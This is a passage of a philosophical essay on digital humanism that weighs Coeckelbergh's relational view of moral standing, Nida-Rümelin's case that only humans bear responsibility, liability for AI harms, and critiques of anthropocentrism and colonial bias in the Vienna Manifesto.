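If the river is remote and nobody has named it or fished in it, the relational view seems to leave it as unprotected as the human-centred view does. But Coeckelbergh says in *The Moral Standing of Machines* that people can't deny their relations with the animals they eat, because eating them is already a relation. By the same reasoning, the operator has a relation with the river as soon as the pumps start, whether or not anyone cares about it.

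That is a good reply, but it doesn't tell the planner what to do. Pumping a river dry is also a way of relating to it, so the planner needs some way to tell good relations from bad ones and to weigh the fish against a hospital whose records are on the servers. The human-centred planner has a crude method for making such choices, while Coeckelbergh offers no method, only questions that the planner should have asked earlier.

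People would make the decision under any of these approaches. The planners differ over whose interests count, but none of them has to hand control of the pumps to a machine.

### Does his view imply duties to AI systems?

If relations can give moral status to a river, they might also give it to a chatbot. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh accept that possibility. They write that an AI system's moral significance depends on its place in social life and on the responsibilities people have towards it, and that calling it "just a machine" ignores how people construct moral standing.

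Coeckelbergh is more reserved about the moral standing of robots than Gunkel, who wrote *Robot Rights*. In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, he doubts that relations with robots will ever make the kind of ethical demand that another person makes, and he regards animals as a more urgent concern. He does see room for something between a mere machine and a true other. *Why Care About Robots* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) calls for less certainty and more caution and patience on the question. So his view permits duties to AI systems in particular settings but doesn't establish a general duty to them.

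AI systems reveal a weakness in the relational view that animals don't, because a company can design how its product appears. If moral status depends on appearance and social role, the company could raise a chatbot's status by making it more charming, while a conscious system running unnoticed on a server would have none. Sebo's approach gives the opposite result in both cases, which seems right, even though nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines.

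Coeckelbergh's best response is that when an elderly person has become attached to the robot Paro, people should discuss that relation instead of the robot's moral standing. They could ask whether the attachment is good for the person, who profits from it, and whether the robot has replaced human visitors. These questions are useful even if Paro feels nothing, and asking them would also expose a company that makes its chatbot charming to keep its users, but it wouldn't help a conscious system running on a server.

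## How do digital humanists and other critics deal with the charge of human-centredness?

The Munich philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin gives the firmest defence of a special place for humans. He thinks that only people can be responsible for what they do, because people can weigh reasons and act on them and machines can't. Other digital humanists concede more to the critics, and some of the critics are less opposed to human-centredness than they sound.

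### Why Nida-Rümelin won't let machines take responsibility

In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin (2022) attacks two claims about computers. "Strong AI" is the claim that human thought and computer processes don't differ in kind. "Weak AI", as he defines it, is the claim that computers could in principle simulate all human thinking and deciding. The philosopher John Searle, who coined both terms, used "weak AI" for the much more modest claim that computers are useful for studying the mind.

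Nida-Rümelin uses Searle's Chinese room thought experiment to argue against strong AI. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person inside follows the rules to match the characters by shape and passes other characters back. The answers look like those of a native speaker, but the person inside hasn't understood a word. Nida-Rümelin concludes that a computer can simulate understanding without having any. He likewise argues that behaviour alone doesn't settle whether someone is in pain, since a dental patient who keeps perfectly still may be in agony.

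Philosophers have argued about the Chinese room for over forty years. A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, might understand Chinese. Nida-Rümelin denies this because he thinks the room has no intentions or expectations, but that is close to assuming what he set out to prove.

His case against weak AI is less convincing. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic, and a machine can check proofs from it, then some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. Following the philosopher John Lucas, Nida-Rümelin concludes from this that the human mind doesn't work like an algorithm. But people can tell that such a statement is true only if they know that the axioms are consistent, and a machine can reason from the same assumption. He also writes that even elementary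 logic doesn't allow "algorithmic proof writing". In fact, given enough time, a program can find a proof of any valid formula of first-order logic, though it can't always tell when no proof exists. AI systems now also find new proofs of hard theorems.

Finally, Nida-Rümelin argues that genuine innovation would be impossible if people were as deterministic as computers, because someone could in principle foresee every new idea. But an idea can follow from fixed rules and still be new to everyone. For example, a chess program can beat human players with a move nobody had considered.

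His conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on this. If a bank uses software to refuse loans, its managers chose the software and can answer for the results, whether or not the software understands what a loan is. Nida-Rümelin argues that digital technology widens human responsibility, because people can do more with it, and that they must not "duck away" behind the supposed autonomy of machines.

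Nida-Rümelin applies this to generative AI in *What is digital humanism*. People who treat ChatGPT as a knowledgeable, well-meaning adviser commit what he calls animism, attributing souls to inanimate things. The opposite mistake is to see oneself as a digital machine. He thinks someone who really believed that would have to give up the idea that deliberation is open-ended, and with it personal responsibility.

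In the same article he writes that humans share fear, joy, pleasure and pain with many other species, and that only deliberation sets them apart. This gives him a partial answer to the charge of anthropocentrism, because humans may be the only beings with duties and still have duties to other animals. A dog can't be responsible for biting the postman, but its owner can still owe it food and care. Nida-Rümelin also wants technology to help "preserve ecological systems", partly for the sake of future generations. He doesn't develop the point about animals, though, and his account of humanism is mostly about human reason, with very little on what people owe to other species.

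Lawyers have a more practical objection to keeping all responsibility with humans. The Parmenides Foundation's *Parmenides Center for Digital Humanism* page, which describes a centre built on Nida-Rümelin's ideas, rejects the view of software agents as "responsible e-persons". Mady Delvaux had proposed roughly that in a report for the European Parliament, with the most advanced robots becoming "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte (2024), in *Do we really need a “Digital Humanism”?*, take the proposal seriously. They draw on the jurists Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, who identify three situations that existing liability law handles badly:

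- A single system makes a decision that its owner couldn't have predicted.
- A person and a program work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions.
- Many algorithms interact, and nobody can identify which of them caused the harm.

If courts insist on finding a human at fault in such cases, victims may get nothing. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte think a humanism with this result would be unjust by its own standards. They present the choice as between legal status for AI systems and a growing number of accidents for which nobody is held responsible.

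Lawmakers could also make whoever operates a system pay for the damage regardless of fault, as many countries already do with owners of dangerous animals. Legal personality doesn't require a mind, since companies have it, so a digital humanist could accept electronic persons as a way to compensate victims without believing that robots understand anything. But a robot has only the money that its owner or insurer puts up, so humans would pay in the end.

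### Prem's five principles

Prem tries to state what digital humanists have in common. He bases his account on the Vienna Manifesto, the movement's books and lectures, and his own part in its discussions, and reduces it to five principles:

- Digital technologies are changing people and their lives. Prem means this partly in a literal sense, and mentions research linking children's screen use to short-sightedness.
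- Digital technology must protect people and the environment. Human dignity is central here. If privacy belongs to dignity, for example, people can't simply sell it by contract.
- Digital technology should strengthen democracy and society. Prem worries about companies such as Amazon and Apple, which own the markets where others trade and can write the rules.
- People can shape how digital technology is used. Lee may be right that nobody fully controls its evolution, but farmers don't control nature either, and they still breed animals.
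- Machines are not people. The differences are fundamental, they matter, and technology should not blur them.

While explaining the last principle, Prem writes that digital humanists are "neither post- nor transhumanists". Two pages later he says that digital humanism "should be characterised as a type of critical post-humanism". These statements are consistent because, as a footnote explains, he uses "post-humanism" in two senses. The first is the expectation that a super-intelligent AI will overtake humans and make their bodies, and eventually humans themselves, useless. Prem has writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil in mind, and finds their disregard for human beings "completely alien" to the movement. The second, critical posthumanism, is a response to the faults of the older humanism, such as its colonialism and excessive individualism.

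Prem gives several reasons for counting digital humanists among the critics. They object to software designed around the single user, which leaves out society. They have discussed colonialism and how women are represented online, and more recently the environmental harm of computing.

These reasons make digital humanism a self-critical humanism. Whether they also make it posthumanist depends on how strictly we define the term. Many critical posthumanists object above all to ranking humans over animals, nature and machines, and Prem gives up little of that ranking. He writes that digital humanism makes humankind "the measure of all things digital" and aims to reserve a special place for people. His second principle puts the environment beside people, but he explains it as keeping the environment "liveable and sustainable", which could just as well be for the sake of the people who live in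 it.

Prem goes further when he discusses what kind of humanism would suit the movement. Humanists have traditionally looked for the feature that makes humans unique, such as reason, language or creativity. Prem thinks the Latin idea of *humanitas*, meaning kindness or humane conduct, may be a better basis. Digital humanists would then ask how people treat one another and how technology affects this, and would not need to search for a human essence. For future research, he suggests moving from a "feature-based perspective" on being human towards a more relational view of the environment and of objects, including AI and robots.

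This is close to Coeckelbergh's relational view, and it is hard to reconcile with the fifth principle. If the difference between people and machines is fundamental, it presumably rests on features that people have and machines lack. If relations matter more than features, a robot that has lived with a family for ten years might matter in ways that the principle rules out. Prem could reply that people may form relations with robots and still know what robots are. He doesn't say this, but he does admit an "inherent paradox" in digital humanism. Computer scientists model practically everything, including living beings, as computation, which suggests that humans and machines are equivalent. Digital humanists want to use that technology while denying the equivalence.

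Although Prem belongs to Coeckelbergh's research group, he doesn't cite him, so the resemblance is no evidence that Prem was answering his colleague.

### Is there a fixed human nature to defend?

Lucci and Osti (2024), in *Exit (digital) humanity*, argue that digital humanists who want to protect the human rely on an unexamined idea of what the human is. Lucci and Osti look at three founding texts: the Vienna Manifesto, a French book by the historian Milad Doueihi, and the 2023 edition of the book by Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld. Doueihi measures online friendship against Aristotle's and Cicero's ideal without mentioning that this was friendship between free men in slave-owning societies. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that digital technologies "neither change the essence of man nor the human condition".

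Lucci and Osti reply that much of what people take to be human nature is recent. People have lived in permanent settlements for only about 5 per cent of the species' history, and skeletons from the first large settlements are shorter and have worse teeth than those of earlier hunter-gatherers. Village life, with its neighbours and family property, is therefore only one way of being human. They conclude that a human being exists only through a relationship with techniques, so nobody can define the human first and then ask what technology does to it.

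Some of their evidence is thin. They find a conservative outlook in Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's statement that digital humanism "leaves the church in the village", but this is a common German idiom for keeping a sense of proportion. The next sentence, about the "far-reaching immutability of human nature", supports their reading much better. They are also hard on the Vienna Manifesto, in which they find a settled idea of what it means to be human, although the manifesto says that digital technologies are calling that idea into question.

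In *Are we done with (Wordy) manifestos?*, Pezzano (2024) makes a more hopeful version of the same argument. He distinguishes an "extroverted" digital humanism, which asks how people can make technology more humane, from an "introverted" one, which asks how technology changes people. He thinks the Vienna group does mostly the first. Yet printed books helped to shape the Renaissance humanists themselves, partly by training readers to compare, classify and doubt. If books helped to form the kind of reason that humanists admire, digital media may form another kind. Pezzano expects simulations and video games to teach people to think by trying things out in a changing world, whereas books taught readers to reconstruct a world from symbols. He therefore holds that any "de-humanization" also brings a further "re-humanization".

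That slogan is too comforting. A new medium may well produce new habits of mind, but they won't necessarily be as good as the old ones. We need a standard to decide whether people who let a chatbot do their reasoning have become differently human or merely worse at reasoning, and Pezzano's best candidates for one come from the humanism of the book.

Helga Nowotny, a sociologist of science, had already raised the question inside the movement. Pezzano quotes her from the 2022 book: "what makes us human and how does the interaction with digital machines change us?" Nowotny supports digital humanism but expects tensions in it. People trust the devices they use every day but also fear that these devices will dominate them. They hand decisions to predictive algorithms, whose forecasts can come true because people act on them. She thinks a list of ethical principles won't be enough, and that digital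 humanists will need shared habits and a feeling for different social settings.

Giovanni Adorni has since made a similar complaint about the movement in *Cyber Humanism in Education*. According to Adorni, digital humanists see people as subjects to protect and technologies as objects to regulate. Adorni thinks this leads to a defensive concern with plagiarism, bias and surveillance in schools, while teachers overlook how AI changes what counts as knowing something. Adorni wants students and teachers to become "algorithmic citizens" with a say in which systems their institutions buy and how they use them. In class, students might ask a chatbot for several conflicting solutions and then criticise each one, treating it as a fallible discussion partner.

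Lucci and Osti, Pezzano, and Adorni all attack the separation of humans from technology, but none of them does much to move humans from the centre. Adorni's stated aim is to reclaim human agency. Lucci and Osti call for decentring humans, but they justify this by the value of human survival. These criticisms support Coeckelbergh's claim that people and technology shape each other, but they do little for nonhuman nature, such as rivers and fish.

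### Whose humanity, and whose values?

Buongiorno and Chiaramonte criticise the ranking of humans above other beings. They start with the colonial charge, which they think the editors of the 2022 book rejected too quickly. The editors still speak of "humans" and "human values" as though these were the same everywhere, and Europeans once used that assumption to present their own values as universal. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte also accuse the editors of a "structural anthropocentrism", in which humans stand above machines and, by implication, above the rest of the living world. They suggest that even the hope of living "in harmony" with nature leaves that hierarchy in place.

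Buongiorno and Chiaramonte propose coexistence in place of control. They borrow an example from Bruno Latour, who was responding to the argument over whether guns or people kill. He says that a person holding a gun is a new combination that may act in ways neither would alone, so responsibility should be shared across it. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte don't want to treat humans and things as equals in every respect, because then nobody could hold humans to account for the damage. They also keep freedom and self-determination as values, but want people to see them as products of European history that free-market politicians have used for their own purposes.

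Prem's answer to the colonial charge is more useful than the editors' denial. He accepts that humanists often had the educated white European man in mind when they wrote about "man". He also notes that a few countries design technology around their own values and export it to everyone else. He therefore thinks digital humanists should bring other cultures and feminist positions into the design, and should sometimes limit a technology for cultural reasons. This would be a real change, although Prem gives no example of a limit he would accept.

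In *Digital humanism as a bottom-up ethics*, Serrano, Striano and Umbrello (2024) propose that users, developers, ethicists and members of marginalised groups work out together which values are at stake in a given technology. They belong to a French-speaking school of digital humanism at the Collège des Bernardins in Paris, and they regard the Vienna Manifesto as too "top-down" because its principles were fixed in advance. One of their test cases is a study at the University of Arizona, in which a researcher tracked students' ID card swipes across the campus for three years to learn about their routines and friendships and how these related to dropping out. A principle of privacy would apply immediately, but students might also have worries that no manifesto lists. The procedure would also give citizens more of the voice that Coeckelbergh wants for them, but animals would have a voice only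 if a participant chose to speak for them.

Christian Fuchs, a Marxist media theorist, thinks economic power is the main problem. Serrano and colleagues cite him for the view that humans should actively shape technology and not just be shaped by it, which is also the manifesto's central demand. But Fuchs argues, in what he calls Radical Digital Humanism, that people can't do this while companies run digital technology for profit and treat users and workers as means to it. On this view, capitalism has pushed humans out of the centre, and the remedy is to put them back. His politics are thus much more radical than the Vienna Manifesto's, and they don't draw on posthumanism.

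### Who has answered Coeckelbergh?

Most of these papers appeared in the *Journal of Responsible Technology* between January and April 2024, alongside Coeckelbergh's own, which left little opportunity to reply to him. Pezzano cites an older work by Coeckelbergh on robots, but only in passing. The closest to a direct response is the editorial. *Introduction* (Lingua and colleagues, 2024) describes his article as a critique of the Vienna Manifesto that is sympathetic to its intentions. Lingua and colleagues take him to argue that posthumanist ideas could strengthen a certain kind of humanism.

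Lingua and colleagues offer a general defence of humanism rather than examining his arguments one by one. Following the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, they suggest that each age creates a new humanism to oppose whatever alienates people at the time. Renaissance humanists opposed dogma, and Enlightenment humanists opposed rigid social hierarchies. The editors concede that feminist, decolonial and posthumanist critics "have hit the mark", since earlier humanists left out much of humanity, but they think humanism should therefore be widened rather than abandoned.

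The defence works well for people whom humanists once excluded, because they too can suffer alienation and demand to be counted. It is less clear how it would extend to animals or ecosystems. A river that loses its fish to a data centre is harmed but hardly alienated, so humanists whose aim is to cure alienation would need another reason to care about it.
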